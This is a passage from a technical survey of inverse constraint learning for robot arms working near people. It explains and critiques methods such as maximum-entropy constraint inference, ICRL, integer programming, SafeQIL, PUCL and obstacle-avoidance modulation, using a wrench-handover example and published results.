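The method starts from a nominal model, an MDP with a known reward but without the constraint that the learner is looking for. It also needs an assumption about how people choose paths. Scobee and Sastry take theirs from maximum-entropy IRL, an established way of learning rewards, in which people usually choose good paths but sometimes choose worse ones. If R(ξ) is the total reward of a path ξ, and C is a set of forbidden states and actions, the probability that the demonstrator takes the path is

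$$P_C(\xi)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} & \text{if } \xi \text{ respects } C\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi \text{ respects } C} e^{R(\xi)}$$

Dividing by Z(C) makes the probabilities of all allowed paths sum to 1. The formula is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain.

For N independent demonstrations, the probability of the whole set is the product of the individual ones:

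$$P_C(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N}e^{R(\xi_i)}$$

This holds as long as no demonstration breaks C. If one does, the product is zero. The rewards of the recorded paths are fixed, so a constraint can affect the result only through Z(C). Each path that C rules out removes a positive term from Z(C), which raises the probability of the demonstrations. Ruling out a path with a high reward removes a large term.

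Let p be the probability that a demonstrator without the constraint would have taken one of the paths that C forbids. Then Z(C) is (1 − p) times its original value, and the demonstrations become 1/(1 − p)^N times as likely. The best explanation is therefore the constraint that rules out the most paths people would have been expected to take, without ruling out any they took.

Suppose the wrench can travel by only two routes. The short one passes the worker's face and has a reward of −4, while the long one swings low and wide and has a reward of −6. All ten demonstrations take the long route. Without a constraint, the probability of the long route is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.119.

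| | Short route | Long route | Ten demonstrations of the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.881 | 0.119 | about 6 in 10 billion |
| Short route forbidden | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One handover by the long route would be weak evidence of a constraint, because an unconstrained colleague would choose that route about one time in eight. Ten in a row would be very unlikely without a constraint, if the assumed reward is right.

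The inference also depends on the scale of the reward. Scobee and Sastry's full model multiplies R by a factor β, which describes how closely the demonstrator pursues the reward. With β = 0.1, the colleague would choose the long route 45% of the time even without a constraint. Ten such choices would have a probability of about 3 in 10,000, nearly 600,000 times the earlier probability. A designer who overestimates how consistently people minimise distance will therefore infer constraints too readily.

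### Adding one constraint at a time

Maximising the likelihood has an obvious flaw. The best possible score goes to the constraint that forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do, and a robot that learned it could only replay recordings. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering small constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature. A feature is any property that the designer has defined, such as "the blade points at a person". Their algorithm adds these candidates greedily:

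1. Start with no constraints.
2. Discard every candidate that any demonstration violates.
3. For each remaining candidate, calculate the probability that a path under the current constraints would violate it at least once, and select the candidate with the highest probability.
4. Calculate how much closer the selected candidate would bring the model's predictions to the demonstrations. If the improvement is at or below a threshold, stop. Otherwise, add the candidate and return to step 2.

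Step 4 measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In the two-route example, it falls from 2.13 to 0 once the short route is forbidden.

Choosing constraints greedily can miss the best combination, but after two rounds the chosen constraints rule out at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would rule out. With more rounds, they still rule out at least about 63% of what the best set of the same size would.

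Scobee and Sastry settled on a threshold of 0.1. Each new constraint reduces the KL divergence by −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability from step 3, so the threshold admits a candidate only if p exceeds about 9.5%. This has two consequences for a robot near people.

First, the algorithm can't infer a prohibition that the demonstrator had little reason to break. Suppose a third route runs behind the worker's back, where he can't see the wrench coming, and has a reward of −12. The colleague never uses it because it is dangerous. Once the short route is forbidden, the model predicts that she would take the third route in only about 0.25% of handovers even if it were allowed. Its absence from the recordings is therefore weak evidence of a prohibition, and the algorithm treats the route as allowed. If a trolley later blocks the long route, the robot will go behind the worker's back.

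A small set of demonstrations also produces false constraints. The stopping rule doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, so the algorithm can infer a constraint from one as easily as from a hundred. Suppose a colleague has no constraints and a harmless position lies on 10% of the paths she might take. One demonstration will miss the position 90% of the time, ten will all miss it 35% of the time, and a hundred will all miss it fewer than 3 times in 100,000. Whenever they all miss it, the algorithm can declare the position forbidden.

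### Tests on a grid and with walking volunteers

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated nine-by-nine grid, where an agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and loses reward for the distance it covers. The true constraints included forbidden states, actions and features. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm recovered constraints of all three types, and those it selected were correct. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would almost never make that move.

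They also varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold, with ten independent draws for each setting. The share of false constraints fell with more demonstrations and rose with lower thresholds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model fitted the demonstrations closely, but many of its constraints were false. A close fit to a few demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that a learned constraint is real.

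In the second test, sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle to a fixed point. The researchers divided the floor into cells one foot (about 30 cm) wide. They learned the reward, rather than guessing it, by applying ordinary IRL to recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm then found the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It missed some of the cells the obstacle covered, but the cells it marked made those unlikely to be visited. It also marked three free cells.

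This design handles the unknown reward well, and a factory could copy it by recording handovers with and without a person in the way. But the volunteers were avoiding a physical object they could see, so the test doesn't show that the algorithm can recover a rule of caution that people follow to different degrees. The test also didn't include a robot acting on the result.

Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If the colleague is in a hurry once in ten handovers and passes the wrench by the short route past the face, forbidding that route would give the recordings a probability of zero. The algorithm would therefore have to allow it.

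### From a list of states to a neural network

The greedy algorithm checks candidates one by one, which is impossible for a real robot arm. If an engineer divides the range of each of seven joints into 20 steps, the arm has 1.28 billion positions, before counting its speed or the worker's position. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) replaced the list of candidates with a neural network. The network takes a state and an action and outputs a number ζ between 0 and 1, where a value near 1 means "allowed". The product of these values along a path replaces the yes-or-no condition in Scobee and Sastry's formula.

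To train the network, a program changes its parameters θ in the direction that makes the demonstrations more likely:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\xi_i)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\xi)\right]$$

The first term raises the scores of demonstrated paths, and the second lowers the scores of paths that the current policy π_θ takes. The terms cancel where these paths overlap, so the network learns to give low scores to paths that the policy takes but the demonstrator doesn't.

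Training follows the trial-and-error loop described earlier, alternating between a forward step that trains a policy in simulation and a constraint update that adjusts the network. In the wrench example, the first policy would take the short route past the face, and the network would lower that route's score. The next policy might pass just behind the head. If no demonstration went there, the network would lower that route's score too. Training would continue until the policy's paths resembled the colleague's.

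Another term in the training objective rewards values of ζ near 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. Retraining the policy after every update would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse paths from an older policy and reweight them to match the new constraint. They stop reusing them once the old and new policies differ too much. When they removed either measure in one of their simulations, the results worsened.

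The method is meant for hard constraints, but its forward step solves a problem with a soft constraint. The network's output never reaches 1, so even a harmless path has a small cost, and no policy could satisfy a bound of exactly zero. Anwar and colleagues therefore allow a very small average cost. A robot trained this way would still need a separate safety function to enforce a limit on every contact.

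Their experiments used simulated agents with no people present. In a small grid, an agent was supposed to drive around a track and collect rewards from certain tiles, but it could earn more by stepping back and forth on one tile. The learned constraint prevented this. Two larger tests used a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant (with 113 numbers describing its state), both of which could move more easily backwards than forwards. The true constraint, which the learner had to discover, prohibited positions more than 3 units behind the start. In both tests, the method matched the expert's reward and rate of violations. However, the true limit depended on a single coordinate, so these tests show that the method can handle many inputs but don't establish whether it can recover a complicated boundary.

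Anwar and colleagues then moved the constraint learned with Ant to a simpler robot with a different task and to an Ant with two disabled legs. For the simpler robot, they had to retrain the constraint on position alone, because the two robots had little else in common. They compared the constraint with a variant that learns a correction to the reward, which had done equally well on the original tasks. Only the explicit constraint let the new robots reach expert-level performance. The corrected reward kept them at zero violations but restricted them too much to do their tasks well. In the dispute over whether ordinary IRL could replace constraint inference, this result favours keeping the constraint separate when the robot or the task will change.

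Later methods keep the same alternation. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, builds on it and still assumes a known reward. One weakness is that the update lowers the score of every path the policy generates, including safe paths that the demonstrator happened not to take. Positive-unlabelled learning, which the next section describes, treats such paths as unlabelled instead of unsafe.

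### Searching for every forbidden set that fits

Chou and colleagues took a different approach a year before Scobee and Sastry. They assume that a demonstration is the best path the constraints allow, or at most a known percentage worse, and don't model how likely people are to choose each path. Any higher-reward path that obeys the known constraints, such as the arm's range of motion, must then break an unknown constraint somewhere along the way.

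Their program generates such paths at random and divides the space into cells. It gives each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is safe, and searches for values that satisfy

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration}}O(z)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{better-paying path}}O(z)\ge 1$$

The first condition marks every cell on a demonstration as safe. The second requires at least one forbidden cell on each path with a higher reward than the demonstration. Finding whole-number values that meet such conditions is called integer programming, which standard software can do.

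A path with a higher reward than the demonstration contains many cells, any of which could be the forbidden one. The program therefore keeps most of the demonstration and varies a short stretch. If moving only one point increases the reward, the new point must be forbidden.

Several forbidden sets may still fit the data. To find which cells must be forbidden, the program assumes each cell in turn is safe and searches again. If no solution remains, the cell is in every forbidden set that fits. In a grid of five cells by five, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden sets. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256, and adding the higher-reward paths reduced them to 3. Further demonstrations could not distinguish the last three, because no task in that grid had a shorter path that crossed just one of the two uncertain cells.

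Chou and colleagues prove a more general limit on what safe demonstrations can reveal. If the robot can move at most Δx in one time step, demonstrations can identify a state as forbidden with certainty only if it lies within Δx of the forbidden region's boundary. An arm that moves at 1 m/s and updates every 0.05 s could learn at most the outer 5 cm of the zone around a worker's head. This outer layer would be enough if it had no gaps, since the arm would have to cross it to get deeper. But when the reward is based on path length, gaps are common along straight edges, where no shortcut enters the region at only one point.

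The certainty also depends on how good the demonstrator is. In the two-route example, the colleague takes the route with a cost of 6 instead of the one with a cost of 4. If her route is at most 10% worse than the best allowed path, that path has a cost of at least 6/1.1, or 5.45, so one demonstration is enough to show that the shorter route breaks a constraint. If her route might be 50% worse, the best allowed path could have a cost as low as 4, and even a thousand demonstrations of the longer route would not prove that the shorter one is forbidden.

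Chou and colleagues relax the assumption for human demonstrators. They recorded people steering around a box and between trees in a driving simulator. They treated any path with a cost below 90% of the human path's cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, they assigned a probability of being unsafe that fell as the cost rose. The estimated constraint had the largest error of all their experiments, which they attribute to wrongly labelled paths.

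Grids also become unmanageable as the number of dimensions grows. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) therefore search for shapes, such as boxes with unknown edges, instead of individual cells. They applied this to a seven-joint arm whose gripper had to stay within a box of permitted positions and angles. Their example is an arm that carries a cup to a person without spilling it or coming too close.

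With seven computer-generated demonstrations, everything the method marked as certainly safe or certainly unsafe was correct. In a second version, a person recorded five demonstrations by moving the arm in virtual reality. The recovered limits were close to the true ones, but the method marked a little too much as unsafe. A neural network trained on the same computer-generated paths was less accurate, and its accuracy sometimes fell with more of them.

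These results depend on the designer knowing that the limit is box-shaped. If the true region needs three boxes and the program uses two, the guarantees no longer hold. Allowing more boxes than necessary preserves them but leaves more of the space undecided. In many of their examples, the researchers also chose informative demonstrations, whereas a worker on a normal shift would give whatever handovers the job required. Generating enough higher-reward paths is also a burden, which methods based on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions avoid.

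Scobee and Sastry's model can tolerate a demonstrator who sometimes takes a needlessly long path, but it gives only the most likely constraint. Integer programming separates regions whose status is certain from those that are undecided, so a cautious planner for a robot near people could avoid both the forbidden and the undecided regions. But its conclusions are no longer certain if the demonstrator performs worse than assumed, and it is hard to measure how far a nurse's movements are from optimal.

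### SafeQIL and learning without an explicit constraint

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) present SafeQIL, a method that does not map forbidden states. They object to scoring whole paths, as Anwar and colleagues do, because one doubtful step can make the rest of the path look unsafe. Small doubts also compound, so a path of 100 steps scores only 0.37 even if the network gives each step a value of 0.99.

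SafeQIL evaluates individual steps using Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the robot expects after taking it. A second network, the discriminator, estimates how closely each state resembles those in the demonstrations. The robot learns from the ordinary task reward in familiar states but receives a penalty in unfamiliar ones, where training also lowers any Q-value that exceeds that of the closest demonstrated step. For example, if a shortcut past the face leads to an unfamiliar state and has a Q-value of 10, while the closest demonstrated step has a Q-value of 9, training pulls the shortcut's value towards 9 or below. The robot can also learn that actions leading back to familiar states are better than those that don't.

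The cap is meant to keep a large reward from outweighing a fixed penalty. But it is applied through a term in the training objective, so the learned values may still exceed it. SafeQIL also treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe, which may be reasonable near a patient but will penalise harmless movements that nobody demonstrated.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested the method on four simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a public set of benchmarks. People recorded 40 demonstrations of each task by controlling the agent with a keyboard. The researchers trained each method three times and tested it for 40 episodes each time. The table shows the average reward and then the average safety cost per episode. ICRL is Anwar and colleagues' method, and the table shows whichever of two settings had the lower cost. VICRL is a variant that estimates a probability distribution over constraints. The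 unconstrained agent learned from the task reward alone.

| Task | Unconstrained | ICRL | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 27.5 / 49 | −0.5 / 43 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392 | 8.2 / 34 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −15.8 / 146 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
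| Push an object | 1.5 / 245 | 1.2 / 179 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than ICRL on every task, and its cost was 30% to 92% lower than the unconstrained agent's. Its advantage over VICRL is less clear. VICRL had the lower average cost on three of the four tasks, though on two of those it lost far more reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that SafeQIL balances reward and cost better, but its reward was negative on the button and pushing tasks, so it hardly mastered them. Results also varied widely between training runs. On the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost was 73, larger than the average of 70.

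The evidence for the cap itself is weak. When the researchers removed it on the goal task, the average cost fell from 34 to 29, but the standard deviation rose from 3 to 14. They interpret this as a loss of consistency, which is plausible, but three training runs are too few to measure consistency well.

The last column of the table, which shows the human demonstrators, matters most for work near people. They incurred no safety cost on any task, and on three of the four they also earned more reward than SafeQIL. All the learning methods broke the constraints despite having 40 examples of safe behaviour. SafeQIL also produces no explicit boundary that an engineer could compare with a required separation distance, so the only way to check its limits is to test the policy's behaviour.

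## A robot arm that infers clearances and speed limits

States far from any that a demonstrator visited are the most likely to be forbidden. Papadopoulos and Vouros use this idea to penalise unfamiliar states. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, had already used it to draw an explicit boundary between allowed and forbidden states. Like Anwar and colleagues' method, their method, PUCL, needs a known reward and a way to try out paths.

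### Labelling only part of a shortcut

PUCL takes its name from a branch of machine learning that trains a classifier on positive and unlabelled examples. In PUCL, "positive" means safe, and every demonstrated state counts as safe. PUCL uses Chou and colleagues' idea that a path with a higher reward than the demonstration must break a hidden constraint. It is unknown which states on that path break the constraint, so its states start unlabelled.

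Suppose the colleague never brings the wrench closer than 40 cm to the worker's face, and the policy finds a shortcut that passes at 10 cm. The shortcut still starts at the same tool rack and ends at the same hand. Anwar and colleagues' maximum-entropy method lowers the score of the whole shortcut, including the stretches that the demonstrations share. Peng and Billard show that this conflict can lead a network to forbid states the demonstrator visited. PUCL marks only the middle of the shortcut as unsafe, in a loop of six steps:

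1. Update the policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current learned constraint.
2. Run the policy from the starting point of each demonstration.
3. Discard every run that earns too little compared with the matching demonstration.
4. On the remaining runs, mark as unsafe each state that lies further than a threshold d_r from the demonstrations.
5. Train a neural network to separate demonstrated states from marked ones.
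6. Store the marked states in a memory buffer, which supplies them again in later rounds.

The distance in step 4 is an average over the k nearest demonstrated states:

$$S(s)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s'\in N_k(s)}\lVert s-s'\rVert,\qquad s \text{ is marked unsafe if } S(s)>d_r$$

Peng and Billard set k to 1 in their obstacle tests, so S was the distance to the nearest demonstrated state. The program also marks the state on each run that is closest to those already marked. Otherwise, the boundary would be inaccurate wherever the demonstrator passed very close to the true limit.

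The reward filter in step 3 keeps the network from learning false limits from a badly trained policy. A policy that moves into an empty corner of the workspace visits many unfamiliar states but collects little reward, so the program discards those runs. To allow for imperfect demonstrators, the filter uses a tolerance δ and keeps a run if (1 − δ) times its reward is at least the demonstration's reward.

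As printed, that rule works only for positive rewards. The arm's reward is minus the length of its path, and multiplying a negative number by 0.97 makes it larger. With δ = 0.03, the printed rule would keep paths up to 3% longer than the demonstration, when it should keep only those at least 3% shorter. A reimplementation would need to multiply the demonstration's reward by (1 − δ) instead.

The memory buffer addresses constraint forgetting, a term from *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024), an earlier version of the work. Once a policy avoids a forbidden region, its new runs contain no data from there, and the network may drift back to treating the region as safe. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm doesn't have this problem because it never removes a constraint from its list. When Peng and Billard removed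 the buffer from the earlier version, accuracy kept oscillating in a task with an irregular obstacle, but the removal made little difference in a task with a single straight wall.

### Who chooses the distance threshold

The user chooses d_r, which Peng and Billard describe as the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region. Suppose the true limit is 30 cm from the worker's face and the colleague always stays 40 cm away. The nearest safe examples are then at 40 cm and the nearest unsafe ones are d_r closer to the face, so the network's boundary can fall anywhere between them.

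| d_r | Where the boundary can fall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 37 to 40 cm from the face | Safe, but forbids 7 to 10 cm of harmless space |
| 10 cm | 30 to 40 cm | Safe, and forbids at most 10 cm of harmless space |
| 20 cm | 20 to 40 cm | May let the wrench come 10 cm too close |

The best value of d_r is the gap between the colleague's path and the true limit, but an engineer who knew that gap would already know the limit. Peng and Billard admit that choosing d_r can be tricky, but they consider such a parameter generally unavoidable because infinitely many constraints fit the same demonstrations. Their results depended fairly strongly on d_r, and they used 0.12 for one obstacle task and 0.03 for another.

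The choice is harder still when the state mixes angles, positions and speeds, which have no common unit of distance. In that case, Peng and Billard rescale every dimension and guess what percentage of the policy's states are unsafe. For a simulated running robot with 18 state variables, they assumed about 80% were unsafe.

A small d_r is the cautious choice near people, because a false prohibition usually wastes time, while a false permission can cause an injury. The engineer also has to include the gripper's position relative to the worker's head among the network's inputs. If the network receives only the gripper's position in the room, the forbidden region won't move with her head when she leans forward.

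### Tests with a trained agent as the demonstrator

For the main comparisons, Peng and Billard trained a reinforcement-learning agent that knew the true constraint, and used its recorded runs in simulation rather than human demonstrations. The agent was slightly suboptimal by design, but it pursued the same reward that the learner assumed, and all its recorded runs were safe. A worker on a shift can't be relied on to pursue that reward or to work safely every time.

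In the first two tasks, the tip of a simulated arm had to reach a goal by the shortest path without entering an unknown region. The 2D task had 4 demonstrations and an irregular obstacle made of two ellipses. The 3D task had 10 demonstrations and several tall cylinders. Over ten training runs on each task, PUCL brought the unsafe rate close to zero. The maximum-entropy baseline learned the regions less accurately, and in the 2D task its learned region included states the demonstrator had visited.

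The third task was to infer a speed limit. The arm could move at up to 0.58 m/s along each axis, but the demonstrator stayed below 0.48 m/s along one horizontal axis and 0.19 m/s vertically, as a user who prefers slower motion might. The learner received the obstacle locations and 30 demonstrations. The table shows averages and standard deviations over eight training runs. Overlap is the volume that both the learned and the true constraint forbid, divided by the volume that at least one of them forbids, so a perfect match scores 1.

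| | PUCL | Maximum-entropy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the true constraint | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 0.77 ± 0.26 |
| Unsafe rate | 3.47% ± 3.26% | 28.1% ± 19.2% |

PUCL was clearly better, but its policy still moved too fast in about one of every 29 steps. That violation rate may be acceptable if the speed limit is a user's preference, but not if the law requires it.

A simpler method might also have been enough. An engineer who knows that a speed limit applies separately to each axis can read the highest demonstrated speed off the recordings. Peng and Billard withheld that knowledge to test whether PUCL could find the limit without it. The test is therefore more informative about constraints of unknown shape than about speed limits.

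An unsafe rate alone can be misleading. In the earlier version of the work, Peng and Billard reran Anwar and colleagues' published code on the HalfCheetah runner and compared it with a plain classifier. Both learned equally accurate constraints, but the classifier's policy earned less reward because of a setting in the policy training. The researchers therefore recommend reporting both the constraint's accuracy and the policy's behaviour. PUCL had the most accurate constraint of the four methods in its own test on this robot, but only the second-lowest unsafe rate.

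### What low precision costs in a crowded cell

Peng and Billard also compared two kinds of policy on the 3D task. One was a neural network trained by constrained reinforcement learning, which subtracts a penalty for forbidden states and adjusts the penalty's weight automatically. The other used dynamical system modulation (DSM), a formula that bends a straight path around forbidden regions.

Recall is the share of the truly forbidden space that the robot has learned to avoid. Precision is the share of the avoided space that is truly forbidden. The figures are averages over 15 training runs.

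| | Constrained reinforcement learning | DSM |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | 0.47% | 0.15% |
| Recall | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| Precision | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| Training time | 13.4 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

With DSM, the robot avoided almost all of the forbidden space, but more than half of the space it avoided was harmless. The avoided region was about 2.4 times as large as the forbidden one with DSM and 2.0 times as large with constrained reinforcement learning (recall divided by precision).

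The arm would only take wider turns in an open workspace, but it could run out of room in a crowded cell. If workers and fixtures actually rule out 30% of the cell, an excluded region 2.4 times as large would leave the arm about 29% of the space instead of 70%.

The extra volume would also close gaps between people. Suppose two seated workers each need a clear cylinder with a radius of 40 cm, and the cylinders' centres are 1.1 m apart. That leaves a 30 cm gap that the arm could use. If the extra volume spreads evenly around each cylinder, the learned radius is about 62 cm with DSM or 56 cm with constrained reinforcement learning. Either way, the regions overlap and the arm has to go around both workers. A company that needs faster handovers might then raise d_r, which widens the gap but risks letting the arm come too close.

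Precision doesn't show which parts of the space are wrongly forbidden. Peng and Billard measured it at points spread evenly through the whole space, so some of the wrongly forbidden volume may be in corners that the arm never needs. In the earlier version of their work, they point out that measures of this kind give all forbidden states equal weight, although those near the boundary matter more. An engineer would need to see a map of the learned region.

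DSM's unsafe rate averaged 0.15% over 15 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.56%. Since no run can have a negative rate, these figures are possible only if one run accounts for nearly all the unsafe steps, at a little over 2% of its own steps. Most runs therefore produced a policy that almost never entered the true obstacle. One run produced a much worse policy from the same demonstrations and settings, so a factory that trained its robot only once wouldn't know which kind it had.

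### A guarantee about the learned boundary

Huber, Billard and Slotine (2019), in *Avoidance of Convex and Concave Obstacles with Convergence ensured through Contraction*, developed the form of DSM that PUCL uses. The robot starts with a planned velocity f(s), which points straight at the goal. A matrix then adjusts that velocity near a forbidden region:

$$\dot{s}=E\,D\,E^{-1}f(s),\qquad D=\mathrm{diag}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma},\;1+\frac{1}{\Gamma},\dots,1+\frac{1}{\Gamma}\right)$$

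The matrix E splits the arm's velocity into a part towards or away from a reference point inside the region and parts along the region's surface. Γ measures distance and is 1 on the boundary and larger further away. As the arm approaches the boundary, D reduces the inward part to zero and increases the sideways part to as much as double.

Suppose the arm approaches a spherical region with 0.30 m/s of its planned velocity pointing inwards and 0.30 m/s sideways.

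| Γ | Inward speed | Sideways speed | Total speed | Total with friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.30 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.42 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| 4 | 0.23 m/s | 0.38 m/s | 0.44 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| 2 | 0.15 m/s | 0.45 m/s | 0.47 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| 1 (boundary) | 0 | 0.60 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0 |

The arm stays out of the region but speeds up as it moves along its surface. If the region surrounds a worker, the arm is fastest where it is closest to her. Its speed starts below the 0.46 m/s calculated earlier for a wrench edge striking a free hand and ends above it. *Avoiding Dense and Dynamic Obstacles in Enclosed Spaces* (Huber, Slotine and Billard, 2021) added the friction term in the last column, which slows the arm near a surface. PUCL uses the 2019 version, which has no friction term.

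Huber and colleagues prove that a path which starts outside the region and follows the formula never enters it. In PUCL, however, the network learns the region. If it puts the boundary 20 cm from a worker's face and the true limit is 30 cm, the proof guarantees only 20 cm of clearance.

The proof also assumes continuous motion, whereas a real controller updates in steps. Peng and Billard calculate Γ from the network's output ζ, which is 0.5 on the learned boundary:

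$$\Gamma=1+10\,(\zeta-0.5)^{0.2}$$

With this formula, the arm keeps half its inward speed until ζ falls to 0.50001. Nearly all the braking therefore happens extremely close to the boundary, so the arm could cross it between two updates.

The guarantee that the arm will reach its goal is separate and has stricter conditions. The region has to be star-shaped, which means some point inside it has a straight line of sight to every point on its surface. Even then, an arm that heads exactly for the reference point can get stuck. Huber and colleagues show that the arm may also stop short of the goal when several regions overlap without sharing such a point. Low precision makes overlaps more likely, so an overcautious constraint could leave the arm stopped beside two workers, still holding the wrench.

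### Moving the start and the goal around cups

Peng and Billard also used four cups in two arrangements to test whether a learned constraint still works when the start and goal change. The robot had to reach a target without going near or over the cups, as a person would when carrying something across a table. They learned a constraint for each arrangement, then moved the starting points and goals. DSM bent the new straight-line paths around the learned region without retraining, and the robot avoided the cups.

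The demonstrations came from DSM, the same type of controller that later used the constraint, so the test didn't include the irregularities of human movement. Peng and Billard report no success rate for the test. The result shows that a learned clearance can work with a new goal, but the cups stayed in place when the goals moved, whereas a person being handed a tool may move.

### Real arms and human demonstrations

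PUCL needs a known reward, which is hard to provide in a clinic. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) had already relaxed this requirement. Its method first learns a total reward from demonstrations. It then attributes as much of that reward as possible to the task, using features the designer picks, and treats the rest as a soft constraint. A real Panda arm used the result to carry objects on a tray without tilting them more than 15 degrees. The demonstrations again came from a trained policy in simulation.

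*ILCL* (2025) learns rules in temporal logic, which can describe the order of events as well as forbidden places. A Panda arm used the learned rules to insert pegs into holes at three unfamiliar tilts. The arm needed up to 10,000 steps of real-world practice for each experiment, over four hours. Such practice would be hard to justify with a person within the arm's reach.

In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) learned from human demonstrations. Using a camera that also records depth, they filmed a person pouring from a mug and a person placing a hammer on a shelf. Software tracked a few points on each object, and the program used the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions to find distances and angles that would explain the movements. It also identified when each stage of the task began, because a mug has to stay upright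 while it is being carried but not during pouring.

This approach doesn't need PUCL's threshold d_r, but it assumes that the demonstrations are close to optimal and that the designer supplies the types of constraint to consider. For example, a minimum distance from an object's centre keeps the arm out of a sphere around the object, which suits a cup better than a long bench.

A KUKA arm then performed each task five times from varied starting poses and kept to the learned constraints every time. The learned clearances were off by 2.0 cm for pouring and 0.4 cm for the hammer. The error was 4.5 cm in a third task, in which the real arm carried a cup past an obstacle. These are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the arm would stay too far away or come too close. Five successes in a row are also weak evidence, since a robot that failed 45% of the time would still succeed five times in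 a row about 5% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues' larger simulated test offers evidence on whether robots need explicit constraints. Their method avoided the obstacle in all 1,000 trials of the cup-carrying task. A baseline that learned only a reward from the same demonstrations always reached the goal but avoided the obstacle in only 2.1% of trials.

Better demonstrations could reduce the guesswork in all these methods. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method for choosing start and goal positions where a new demonstration should reveal the most about the uncertain parts of a constraint. In the wrench example, the program might prompt the colleague to demonstrate a handover from the other side of the bench, where the shortest path runs close to the worker's shoulder. Her route would show how much room she leaves around the worker, which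 an engineer using PUCL has to guess when setting d_r.

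## Collaborative assembly and handovers

An assembly robot must bring the right part as well as keep a safe distance from the worker, so much research on collaborative assembly tries to predict what a worker will do next. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) do this by using IRL to learn a reward that describes the order in which a person likes to do a job. Their method doesn't learn a safety constraint, and their study didn't involve a robot.

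### Learning the order of work from a practice task

People assemble the same product in different orders. In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) grouped 18 people by how they built an IKEA bookcase, but their method needed recordings of other people building the same bookcase. The later IRL method replaces those recordings with a short practice task, called the canonical task. The program learns a person's reward from the practice task and uses it to predict their choices in the real assembly.

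This works only if the same features describe both tasks. The researchers chose six. Two of them are 1 if an action uses the same part or the same tool as the previous action, and 0 otherwise. The other four combine an action's physical effort e_p and mental effort e_m, which each person rates in a questionnaire, with ψ, the share of the task already done:

$$R=w_1\,[\text{same part}]+w_2\,[\text{same tool}]+(1-\psi)(w_3e_p+w_4e_m)+\psi(w_5e_p+w_6e_m)$$

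A high w₅ describes someone who leaves heavy work until the end. Suppose w₅ is 1 and the other weights are 0, and she has to fit a wing (physical effort 6) and a propeller (effort 2). She fits one when ψ is 0.1 and the other when ψ is 0.9. Fitting the propeller first gives a reward of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 6, or 5.6. Fitting the wing first gives 2.4.

The program finds the weights with maximum-entropy IRL. It starts with a guess, calculates how often each feature would occur if a person had those weights, and compares the result with the demonstration. If the demonstrator kept the same part four times and the current weights predict two, the program raises w₁. Once the counts match, the program applies the weights to the real assembly. It calculates the total reward that would follow each available action and predicts the action with the highest total reward. The designers supply the rules about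 which actions are possible, such as that a bolt must be inserted before it is tightened.

Nineteen graduate students did a practice task and assembled a model airplane. The practice task had 6 steps and took 3.8 minutes on average, while the airplane had 17 steps and took 8.8 minutes. The program predicted 86.6% of the next actions correctly, compared with 54.3% for random guesses among the available actions.

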